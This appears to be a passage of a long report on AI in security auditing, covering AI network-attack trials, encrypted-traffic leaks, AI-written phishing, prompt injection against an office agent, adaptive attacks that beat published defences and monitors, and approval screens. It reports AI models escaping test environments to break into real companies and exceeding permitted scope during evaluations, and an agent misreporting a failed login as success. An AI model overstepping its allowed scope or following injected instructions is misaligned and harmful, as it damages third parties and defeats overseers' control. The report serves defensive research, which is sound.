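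The lack of defenders is the most important of these differences, because avoiding detection is a separate skill from attacking a network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, scored the two skills separately on short exercises. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts at attacking simulated networks, but in only 52 per cent at evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed Zero Energy, scored 94 and 51 per cent, so GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evading detection. An attacker with a 52 per cent chance of getting past each of five independent checks would go unnoticed only about 4 per cent of the time.

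GPT-5.6 Sol's scores also show that results on short exercises reveal little about a model's ability to carry out long attacks. The model did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra at attacking Irregular's simulated networks, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

Irregular reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but both Astra models broke into Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened. The two organisations may use "hardened" differently. The missing security team, the disabled Windows protections and the router mistake could also account for some of the difference.

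Having a security team is not always much better than having none. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), red teams from the US government's cybersecurity agency took control of the central Windows accounts at two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one security team detected and contained the initial break-in. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, but that should offer little reassurance to a company whose security team would have missed such a break-in.

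On this evidence, the ability to attack is no longer the main limit on an AI audit of an ordinary company network. The auditor needs the real network, or a copy that accurately reproduces the details an attack depends on. A copy of the office agent's network built from the company's files would include the token store but omit the contractor's account and perhaps the route from the monitoring machine. GPT-6.2 Astra could attack that copy for days without finding the chain, because the copy would not contain it.

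### AI agents and people on a live university network

The university trial by Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a real network. They built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model plans the work, other models carry out particular tasks, and a separate step checks each finding before submission. The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

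The researchers scored each finding by adding its technical difficulty to its severity, which ranged from 1 point for an informative finding to 8 for a critical one. They rewarded testers who exploited a weakness and took points off those who only confirmed that it existed. A different formula could have changed the ranking, but not by much. The stronger version of ARTEMIS ranked third for the number of valid findings, second for severity and third for difficulty.

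| Tester | Valid findings | Severity score | Difficulty score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

Lin and colleagues report that in 2025 the version of ARTEMIS that used only GPT-5 cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. It beat half of the people, but 45 per cent of its submissions were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

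ARTEMIS worked through text commands and could not easily operate a web page with a mouse and keyboard. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-control device with a web page. ARTEMIS examined the same device, reported minor misconfigurations, and moved on. It also reported a successful login when the system had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

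One old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page, and the human professionals gave up. ARTEMIS got in because it did not need a browser. It could also investigate several leads at once by running up to eight models in parallel, while one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it.

To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some weaknesses, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them. It found each one at least once, although some needed strong hints. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had trouble recognising the weaknesses but could exploit them once it recognised them. Similarly, in the experiment on logic bugs, Mythos 5 found nearly all the bugs after researchers stated the rule.

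Together, the human testers found 49 different weaknesses, but nobody found more than 13, about a quarter of the total. Most people found the same two, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. An audit of a network this size by one agent or one person would probably miss most of its weaknesses.

The university test was easier than a real attack because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The human testers worked for at most ten hours, while a normal engagement lasts one or two weeks. The sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The models tested are well over a year old, and current models are much better at long attacks. Many can also use a graphical interface.

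AI testing of live systems has since spread to critical infrastructure. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, has used AI to find weaknesses at railroads and hospitals. Wiz has invited other infrastructure operators to apply for free scans, so it has their permission before it starts. The article is evidence that operators will let an AI test live systems, but it does not compare the AI with human testers.

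### AI tests that reached real companies

In summer 2026, AI models attacked organisations without their permission. OpenAI had asked GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model to solve a hacking challenge in pre-release tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes this as a compromise of the platform itself, and says its review has found nothing else as severe.

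Anthropic's Claude also broke into the real systems of three companies during a security test. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude hacked three real-life companies during security capabilities test*, reports that the test environment had internet access and that the victims' own security was lax. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases across the four AI developers, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

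In one of AISI's own evaluations, which began on 25 July, models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond the permitted scope 19 times. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of these events. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the models were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. AISI told OpenAI about the problem on 3 August.

These cases show that permission limits AI auditing separately from ability. A model too weak to leave its test environment cannot attack anyone outside it, whatever its instructions. A stronger model finds more weaknesses for the client, but it can also do more damage if it misunderstands or ignores the scope of the audit. So a company can become less willing to give a model access to its live systems as the model improves.

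A test of the office agent can easily cross the boundary by accident. The agent's login tokens open accounts at suppliers and at an email provider. A testing agent that finds one of those tokens might use it to show that the weakness is real, which would put it inside another company's system. The company can permit tests of its own accounts and machines, but not an attack on its suppliers.

A written scope is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the client has to enforce it with something the testing agent does not control. For the office agent, this could mean:

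- replacing every real login token with a fake one that opens nothing
- blocking all connections except those to machines on the approved list, and checking before the test that the block works
- treating the equipment that separates the test from the internet as a possible target, and watching it as closely as the intended ones
- arranging beforehand who will warn an outside organisation if the agent reaches it

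The university trial was stricter than this in one respect, because its monitors could end a session in three independent ways: stopping the agent's program, shutting down its machine, or cutting the machine's network connection. Lin and colleagues saw no action outside the permitted scope, but their agents were weaker than today's. Continuous watching also takes a lot of staff time. One person working eight-hour days would need nearly two days to watch a single median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic block, so it should stop most out-of-scope actions, with people watching for those it misses.

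In the university trial, Anthropic's Claude Code and a testing system called MAPTA refused the task and found nothing, but ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals. The difference came from the instructions and software around the models. A model may therefore be able to do a test that a product built on it refuses. A product may also agree to run a test that the tester doesn't have permission to carry out.

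Attackers can ignore all of these limits. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects attacks to increase as a result. In September, Martin noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, but by November the NCSC was reporting such a rise. A company that forbids all live testing avoids the risk of an accident, but a criminal using a similar model may then be the first to probe its network for weaknesses.

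### What encrypted traffic reveals about an AI service

An attacker can exploit some network weaknesses without breaking in. The office agent sends emails and documents to a language model run by another company. Encryption hides their content from anyone watching the connection, but not how much data passes or when. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) show that the amount and timing of the data can reveal what a conversation is about.

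A language model produces its answer in fragments, each a word or part of one, and many services send every fragment as soon as it is ready. This is called streaming. Common encryption methods preserve length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

If each packet adds a constant 100 bytes to the text it carries, a packet containing "no" has 102 bytes and one containing "launder" has 107. Someone watching the traffic cannot read either word but can see the sequence of packet sizes and pauses, which tends to be similar for answers on the same topic.

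The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version to a model 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on versions of the question that were not used in training.

They repeated this for 28 models and scored each attack on a scale where 100 per cent is perfect and random guessing gets about 50. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. Packet sizes were usually enough without timing. The attack was weakest against Amazon's and Google's models and one of Microsoft's, where it scored 71 to 84 per cent.

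Somebody monitoring a large network would face a harder problem, because very few conversations would be about the chosen topic. The researchers therefore assumed 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. They estimated that, for the same 17 models, a watcher could find at least 20 per cent of the relevant conversations with 100 per cent precision, meaning no false alarms.

That figure is less certain than it sounds. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision was 100 per cent when the classifier found a fifth of the relevant conversations, but only 10.5 per cent when it found half. A single false alarm could explain the drop. Suppose the test included about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected. One false alarm among them is equivalent to about 4.3 among 10,000. If one conversation in 10,000 is relevant and the classifier finds it half the time, precision is 0.5 / (0.5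 + 4.3), or about 10 per cent. A test of this size cannot distinguish a perfect detector from one whose alarms are mostly false. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these estimates cautiously.

They also tested only one topic, with single questions and clean recordings. A real connection carries other traffic, which could make the attack harder. But their classifiers improved with more data, and a watcher could combine many conversations from the same person.

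The researchers tried three defences, and the table shows how much each lowered the attack's score on GPT-4o-mini, one of the most vulnerable models.

| Defence | How it works | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The service adds text of random length to each fragment | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | The service sends five fragments at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | The service sends fake packets among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% |

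Batching worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o-mini, but batches of five or more fragments removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Packet injection doubles or triples the traffic but does not delay the answer. None of the three defences eliminates the leak, although McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably makes current versions of the attack impractical.

Cloudflare had already introduced padding after earlier researchers used packet sizes to reconstruct plausible versions of a model's answers. OpenAI and Microsoft added it after McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings to providers in June 2025. Providers add the padding on their own servers, so a code-only review of the office agent would not show whether its traffic is padded. The review would show only that the agent encrypts its connection correctly and whether it requests streaming.

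The leak might reveal to an attacker that the company is preparing a lawsuit or negotiating a purchase, though it would not expose the agent's login tokens. An AI auditor could measure this fairly easily by having the office agent work through made-up emails on known topics, recording the encrypted traffic, and testing whether a classifier can tell the topics apart. The known topics serve as the oracle for checking the classifier's output, and the company can permit the recording because the traffic is its own.

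The office agent can also do without streaming, which mainly lets a person start reading before the answer is complete. If the agent asks for whole answers, a watcher sees only the total size and the time taken, but even these can reveal something. McDonald and Bar Or cite a study in which the total length of a model's output, estimated from its response time, helped to identify the language it was translating into.

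## Social engineering of people and of AI agents

An attacker who finds no way in through the office agent's code, processor or network can still try to deceive a person with access, such as the employee who approves purchases, an administrator, or whoever resets passwords at the help desk. The attacker can also try to deceive the agent, which reads email from strangers and acts on some of it. An AI auditor can run thousands of trials on a copy of the agent, but it cannot test the staff this way.

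### How an attack on a person works

In a social-engineering attack, the attacker usually researches the target, prepares a pretext (a false story that explains the contact), makes contact, asks for something, and then misuses the access this provides.

A criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6671 has used this method against law firms, private equity firms and many other businesses throughout 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The call that comes from your own IT desk*, summarises Google's analysis of the group. Its members phone employees, posing as the IT department, and the employee's screen shows the real help desk's number. Google reviewed 18 Bitcoin addresses linked to the group. These addresses held 141.65 bitcoin, worth about $10.7 million when the payments were made. The table compares this attack with a similar one on the company with the office agent.

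| Part | UNC6671 | The office agent's company |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An employee's name, workplace and personal mobile number | The names of the employee who approves purchases and of a regular supplier |
| Pretext | A mandatory security upgrade that has to happen today | The supplier has changed banks |
| Contact | A call to the employee's personal mobile | A call from the "supplier" on a busy afternoon |
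| Request | Log in on a web page that the attackers control | Approve the invoice that is already waiting |
| Misuse | Enter the company's accounts and demand money | Keep the payment and send more invoices |

Calling an employee's personal mobile helps attackers because the company neither manages that phone nor monitors its calls. *Attackers call employees' personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* (Markovic, 2026) describes similar calls that gave attackers access to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services.

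Some attackers create a problem and then offer to solve it. *Hackers bury inboxes in spam then show up on Microsoft Teams* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who flood an employee's inbox with spam, then pose as IT support on Teams and ask for remote access to the employee's computer. The offer of help is believable because the employee really does have a problem with email.

Heaton recommends a callback rule, under which the employee hangs up and calls the IT department on a number from the company's own directory. This works no matter how convincing the caller is, because the attacker does not control the second call.

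### Why no file contains the weakness

The company may already have a callback rule in its staff handbook. A model can check that the rule exists and that it covers calls to personal phones. But it can't determine from the handbook whether an employee with 40 invoices left to process would follow the rule when the caller claims to be the finance director. That depends on the employee's workload and habits, and on how the company treats people who question a senior colleague.

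Phishing means sending deceptive emails to get people to click a link or give up a password, and experiments show that its success depends heavily on authority and circumstance. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, researchers analysed nine simulated phishing emails that a large British public-sector organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees. Appeals to urgency raised the click rate, and appeals to authority raised it more. Yet in focus groups at an engineering firm, employees told the same researchers that they relied on other signs, such as whether the sender seemed genuine. Asking staff what would fool them, whether a person or an AI model asks, is therefore a poor substitute for a test.

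In another experiment, 7,225 students each received one of eight deceptive messages. The message that threatened their course registration got 37.3 per cent of its recipients to click, compared with 13.3 per cent across all eight messages. That threat would presumably have had little effect on people who weren't registered for courses, so the students' vulnerability depended partly on their situation.

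People who work in security can also fall for social engineering. An employee of the security company ReliaQuest gave attackers a password in 2026, according to Markovic's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack*. The company disputes the attackers' claim that they got further.

### What AI can write and what only staff can show

An AI auditor can do a lot of useful work before anyone contacts an employee. It can read the help desk's instructions and notice that anyone who knows a staff number can get a password reset. It can compare the purchasing policy with the office agent's settings and find that neither requires a second check when a supplier's bank details change. It can also write test messages and hold phone conversations using a synthetic voice.

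Employees probably cannot protect themselves by listening for an artificial voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to recordings of scam calls and judged whether each voice was human or AI-generated. They were right 37.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and many were fairly confident in their answers. Even perfect accuracy would have helped only a little, because the human speakers were reading scams too.

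The best evidence on AI-written phishing comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers sent simulated phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university. For each person with a public profile, a program searched the web for their email address. Language models then summarised the results, picked a plausible false sender and wrote a personal message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personal messages, with seven minutes allowed for each. The remaining employees received a generic message.

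| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0 per cent is a share of the emails sent. It would be 10.4 per cent as a share of the emails delivered, which is how the other rates are calculated.

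Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. The true effect may be smaller, because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the web search had found nothing. The researchers also sent generic emails to some people with public profiles, who clicked more often, at about 7 per cent for the AI-written message and 5 per cent for the human-written one. The click rate for personalised emails was roughly one and a half to two times as high as these rates. This estimate is also uncertain, because these comparison groups had only about 300 people each.

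The researcher's own messages worked more than twice as well as the AI's, although with 99 recipients the true rate could be from about 17 to 34 per cent. The AI's messages were cheaper, at about three cents each, while the researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100. The team used only models that run on local computers and did not try hard to find the best ones, so a better-equipped attacker could probably do more.

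A smaller study, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, found no gap between AI and people. Its 101 participants received emails based on their digital footprints. Fully automated emails and those from human experts each got 54 per cent of recipients to click, while ordinary scam emails got 12 per cent. The click rate was 54 per cent here but 10 per cent at the university, so a company has to measure its own staff's rate rather than rely on another study's.

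That measurement requires deceiving people at work. At the German university, the administration and the staff committee had approved the phishing exercises, and the data protection office helped plan the study. Employees received a general warning beforehand, which may have lowered the click rates, and an explanation afterwards. People also read every AI-written email before it was sent and removed four as unsuitable. Participants can consent to a study without knowing what it tests. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 108 older volunteers agreed to join a study about emails, and anyone who clicked a link immediately saw a page explaining the deception.

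### Whether training closes the gap

Many companies respond to phishing with training. The strongest test of this training so far took place at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed 19,789 employees who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked a link saw a training page that differed by group, while those in the fifth saw only an error message.

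On average, the click rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. A false notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients, and one about a change in the vacation policy fooled 30.8 per cent. A company that sent the vacation email before training and the password email afterwards would see its click rate fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything. The hospital avoided this error because its untrained group received the same emails.

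Part of the problem was that few people engaged with the training. In a typical month, only about a tenth of employees clicked and so saw a training page. More than half of the visits to those pages ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed the training in fewer than a quarter of cases. Those who finished an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click next time, but Ho and colleagues could not rule out that people who finish optional exercises are simply more careful. They also found no link between clicking and how recently an employee had completed the hospital's compulsory annual course.

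An AI auditor that writes better test emails will report a higher click rate for the same staff. Each result applies to one email on one day, so a single low click rate is weak evidence of how the same people would respond to a better pretext.

### Why an average misleads

An attacker can also be almost certain to break in even when the click rate is low. Suppose a company has 500 employees, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of complying with an attacker's request. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, so at least one will almost certainly comply. On average, ten will.

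Halving the rate to 1 per cent still leaves a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one person complies. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, the company would need a rate of about one in 10,000, far below any in these studies.

Real employees differ in how likely they are to comply, but this doesn't protect the company. Suppose ten of the 500 always comply and the other 490 never do. The average is still 2 per cent, and an attacker who tries everyone is certain to succeed. A response that affects all the attempts together does help. A spam filter may block every copy of an email, or the first recipient may warn the rest.

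The hospital's figures show how risk builds up over time. In the first month, 9.7 per cent of employees clicked. By the end of the eighth, 56 per cent had clicked at least once, including many who had ignored the earlier emails.

Limiting how many people can do damage reduces an attacker's chance of success much more than training does. If only five employees could release the office agent's login tokens, an attacker who tried each of them once, with a 2 per cent chance of success each time, would have a 9.6 per cent chance of getting the tokens. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Czybik works, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to contain the damage.

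### Simulated employees

If a model could predict how staff would respond, a company could test them without deceiving anyone. Experiments on people are also slow and expensive, and can cover only a few kinds of attack. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) cites work that gave GPT-4 different personality traits and asked it to react to phishing emails. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) simulates an email network in which some AI agents send phishing emails from hijacked colleagues' accounts and others decide whether to trust them. Such a simulation can show which emails fool a model, but this helps protect staff only if the same emails fool people.

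The broadest evidence on this comes from digital twins, models that answer questions as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier answers. One project built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins correctly predicted 72 per cent of the answers the researchers had held back. This is a good result because people do not always repeat their own answers. The twins were 88 per cent as accurate as people were at predicting themselves.

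A later study, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), invited the same people back for new experiments, and the twins largely failed to reproduce their responses. Doing well on questions that resemble the old ones evidently doesn't mean a twin can predict what someone will do in an unfamiliar situation, such as the one a clever pretext is meant to create.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) suggests one reason. The twins made decisions more like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory than like people. They answer without time pressure or anything at stake, and their training may suppress the quick, intuitive answers that phishing often depends on, so simulated employees might be too careful. They could also be too gullible. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email and found instructions under which the agents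 misjudged phishing more than 97 per cent of the time. Simulated phishing typically fools about 9 to 20 per cent of people.

None of this directly measures whether simulated clicks predict real ones, and there seems to be no published comparison. The hospital's ten emails would make a good test because staff responded very differently to messages on similar subjects. A false notice about benefits enrolment fooled 7.6 per cent of them, while the one about vacation fooled 30.8 per cent. A simulation that ranked the ten emails correctly could help a company choose what to test, even if its percentages were wrong. Until someone shows that a simulation can do this, simulated employees are useful for rehearsing a test and removing bad messages, but not for replacing tests on real staff.

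### Prompt injection as social engineering of the agent

The office agent can fall for a pretext too. For example, an attacker posing as a supplier might email an ordinary question about an order, but include a paragraph claiming that a new security policy requires the agent to attach its current login token to its reply. The employee asked only for a summary of the inbox, so if the agent attaches the token, the prompt injection has worked.

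The underlying problem is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang et al., 2026) calls the failure to keep the two apart "instruction boundary collapse". In most traditional programs, the developer can mark an email as data that the program must never execute. But a model has to work out from the wording and context which sentences to obey, and an attacker writes the email to make the model misjudge this.

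Testing the agent is much easier than testing staff. The company can send 10,000 hostile emails to test copies of the agent overnight without humiliating anyone, and no copy will have learned from an earlier email. If none of the 10,000 succeeds, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the agent falls for fewer than about 0.03 per cent of emails of that kind.

That conclusion applies only to emails picked at random from the tester's collection, but a real attacker keeps changing the message until one works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied how much this matters, using 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

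The researchers attacked the defences with methods that adapt. In one of them, a model proposes attack texts, a program scores how well each one does, and the model then writes variations on the best. Attacks of this sort beat most of the 12 defences more than 90 per cent of the time. The defences worked in quite different ways:

- Some add instructions that remind the model which text to trust. Fixed attacks beat two of these as little as 1 per cent of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95 per cent.
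- Some train the model on examples of attacks. One such model had resisted all but 2 per cent of fixed attacks, and adaptive ones succeeded 96 per cent of the time.
- Some use a second model to filter suspicious text. Adaptive attacks got past three of four filters more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time.
- Some run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. One of these let through 76 per cent of attacks, rising to 95 per cent when the attacker knew how the check worked.

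Many of the successful texts resembled the pretexts that work on people, presenting the harmful action as company policy or as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. These were hard for filters to catch because a genuine email might contain much the same message.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the people together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, so the search missed real weaknesses. One human tester would not necessarily do better than the search, because the human result combines the attempts of hundreds of people. The automated methods are also more than a year old, and a current AI agent may be a more inventive attacker.

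The automated attacks on filters were easier because the program received the filter's score after each attempt. A stranger who emails the office agent would never see such a score. An attacker who knows which model the agent uses and can guess its instructions can still build a similar agent and practise on it in private, but can't do this with the employee who approves purchases.

Work from 2026 suggests that the company should test its instructions to the agent as much as it tests the agent's model. The 97 per cent failure rate in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* came from instructions that researchers had optimised to produce failures, so it is a worst case. Still, the instructions were valid, and a company could have written them. A code reviewer cannot tell from their wording how often the agent will be fooled, so the company would have to repeat its tests whenever it changes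 the instructions or the model.

Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and to block the harmful action that results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that records which files an agent has read and what it has made from them, without relying on the agent's own account. If the agent tries to send a file it built from restricted data, the monitor stops it, even when the recipient is allowed to receive other files. For one agent, this cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with a small loss of legitimate work. An attacker who can send many emails might still get through, and the monitor can enforce only written restrictions.

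### The employee who approves purchases

The company's last defence against a bad purchase above $1,000 is the employee who has to approve it. Suppose a hostile email has persuaded the office agent that a supplier has a new bank account. The agent prepares a payment and sends the employee an approval request for "Supplier invoice, October, $4,800". The supplier is real and the amount is correct, but the money will go to the attacker. The employee could discover this only by comparing the account number with the one used for earlier payments, and the request doesn't show the account number.

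Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. Each of their 80 volunteers saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions about requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
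| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. Giving them more facts accounted for most of the reduction in these approvals. Arranging the facts better may also have helped, but the adjusted estimate of its effect ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the best screen and 7 of 30 with the log.

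Even in the best result, the employee approves 24.2 per cent of harmful requests. If each decision is independent, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. People who used the best screen also rejected about one legitimate request in seven, which would mean about 28 mistaken refusals in a month with 200 genuine purchases.

Someone who approves requests at work would probably do worse than these volunteers. Half of what the volunteers saw was harmful, while a purchasing employee might approve genuine orders for months before a false one arrives. The volunteers also spent only about 20 minutes on the task.

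People also approve actions that nobody asked for when no attacker is involved. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of those seven. They allowed about a third of the unrequested purchases, which were travel insurance and an airport lounge pass. An approval is therefore weak evidence that a purchase was part of the task, though not every approval was a mistake, since some participants may have liked the idea of insurance and the money was not real.

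Yan let another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each type of action, participants could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. This group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the people who had no rules. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the matter was already under control, though Yan's experiment cannot confirm that. A rule that forbids payments to a new bank account until somebody has called the supplier would not depend on the employee's attention in the same way.

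Frequent approval requests make these problems worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, so the user could not make an informed choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An office agent that stops asking about a supplier after 20 approvals might therefore be learning from 20 purchases that nobody checked.

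Even approvers who look closely often depend on the agent's own summary, and a deceived agent may write a misleading one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent, which managed email, leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted even "unsure" as noticing.

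Participants who saw only a general warning at the start noticed something in 8.6 per cent of cases. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20.0 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0 per cent. Technical experts noticed slightly less often than other people in all three groups, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to notice to people's concentration on the task, and one participant reported missing any risk alerts for that reason.

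The office agent's approval screen should therefore take the account number from the payment system, not from the agent's summary, and show whether that number has changed since the last payment. The company can test this by placing false purchase requests in the queue and counting how many the employee approves. An AI auditor could write those requests in seconds, but they would deceive the employee as a simulated phishing email does, so the company would need the same permission and would owe the employee the same explanation afterwards.

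## What human red teams and specialist reviewers add

Companies pay people to test their security in three main ways. Reviewers study a system's design and ask what could go wrong, red teams attack the company's networks, buildings and staff, and laboratories test chips and other hardware. AI now does much of the technical work, but people still have to decide what to protect, authorise the test, and take responsibility for any damage.

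### The steps of an engagement

Suppose the company with the office agent hires a red team. The table follows the work from start to finish.

| Step | For the office agent | What AI can do now | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The team lists likely attackers, such as a false supplier or a former contractor | Draft the list from code and documents | Decide which losses the company could not bear |
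| Scope | The team may attack the agent and the purchasing staff, but not the suppliers | List the connected systems | Choose what to include |
| Written authority | The company and the cloud provider give permission | Draft the document and look for gaps | Sign it, with the legal power to do so |
| Rules of engagement | No real payments, and no pretexts about an employee's family | Suggest limits | Agree them, especially for deceiving staff |
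| Reconnaissance | The team collects supplier names, staff roles and open ports | Nearly all of the online research | Visit the office and see whether visitors can walk in |
| Attack | The team tries to steal a token or get a false invoice approved | Attack the network, write emails and make calls | Enter the building or plant a device |
| Stop conditions | The test stops if real money is about to leave | Detect the event and halt | Decide whether to continue |
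| Report | The team describes each attack and suggests fixes | Write a draft with the evidence | Confirm the conclusions and take responsibility for them |
| Retest | The team repeats its successful attacks after the fixes | Rerun the attacks | Accept or reject the remaining risk |

Ajayi forbids testers to send a client's data, passwords or evidence to an outside service unless the rules of engagement and the data-processing terms explicitly allow it. A testing agent that runs on another company's model would send such material at almost every step, so the client has to approve the model's provider as well as the testers.

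### Reviewing the design

A design review is meant to identify rules that the code does not contain. Ajayi asks clients to list the actions that must always have a person's approval or pass a fixed check. For the office agent, the company would have to decide whether changing a supplier's bank details belongs on that list.

A reviewer may ask about a rule that the organization hasn't settled yet. Suppose the question is how a $1,000 purchase limit applies. The purchasing manager thinks it applies to each order, and the finance director thinks it applies to each supplier's daily total. An AI model could have asked the same question, but neither it nor a hired reviewer could settle it. That requires someone with the authority to set the rule, so that person is the hardest to replace here.

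A human reviewer can still help by telling a model what people take for granted. Baird points out in *AI as a Force Multiplier for Security Engineers* that a system may rest on an almost unlimited number of assumptions, many of them obvious to people, and that somebody has to give them to the model. Anthropic's logic-bug experiment partly supports this. Mythos 5 found far more of the bugs when researchers stated the rule, though newer models infer more rules unaided.

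In a sample of past reviews by Sigma Prime, a company that audits blockchain software, an average of 80 per cent of the findings were of kinds the company had seen before. If AI can find most of these, human reviewers can spend more time on rules specific to one system. But the figure covers only flaws the reviewers found, and the less familiar 20 per cent could have caused most of the damage.

### Threat-led tests of European banks

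The European Union has unusually detailed rules for human red teams in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on the security of financial firms' computer systems that has applied since January 2025. An ordinary penetration test is an authorised attack, often on a single system. DORA's threat-led tests imitate attackers likely to target a particular firm, and they cover its staff and procedures as well as its technology.

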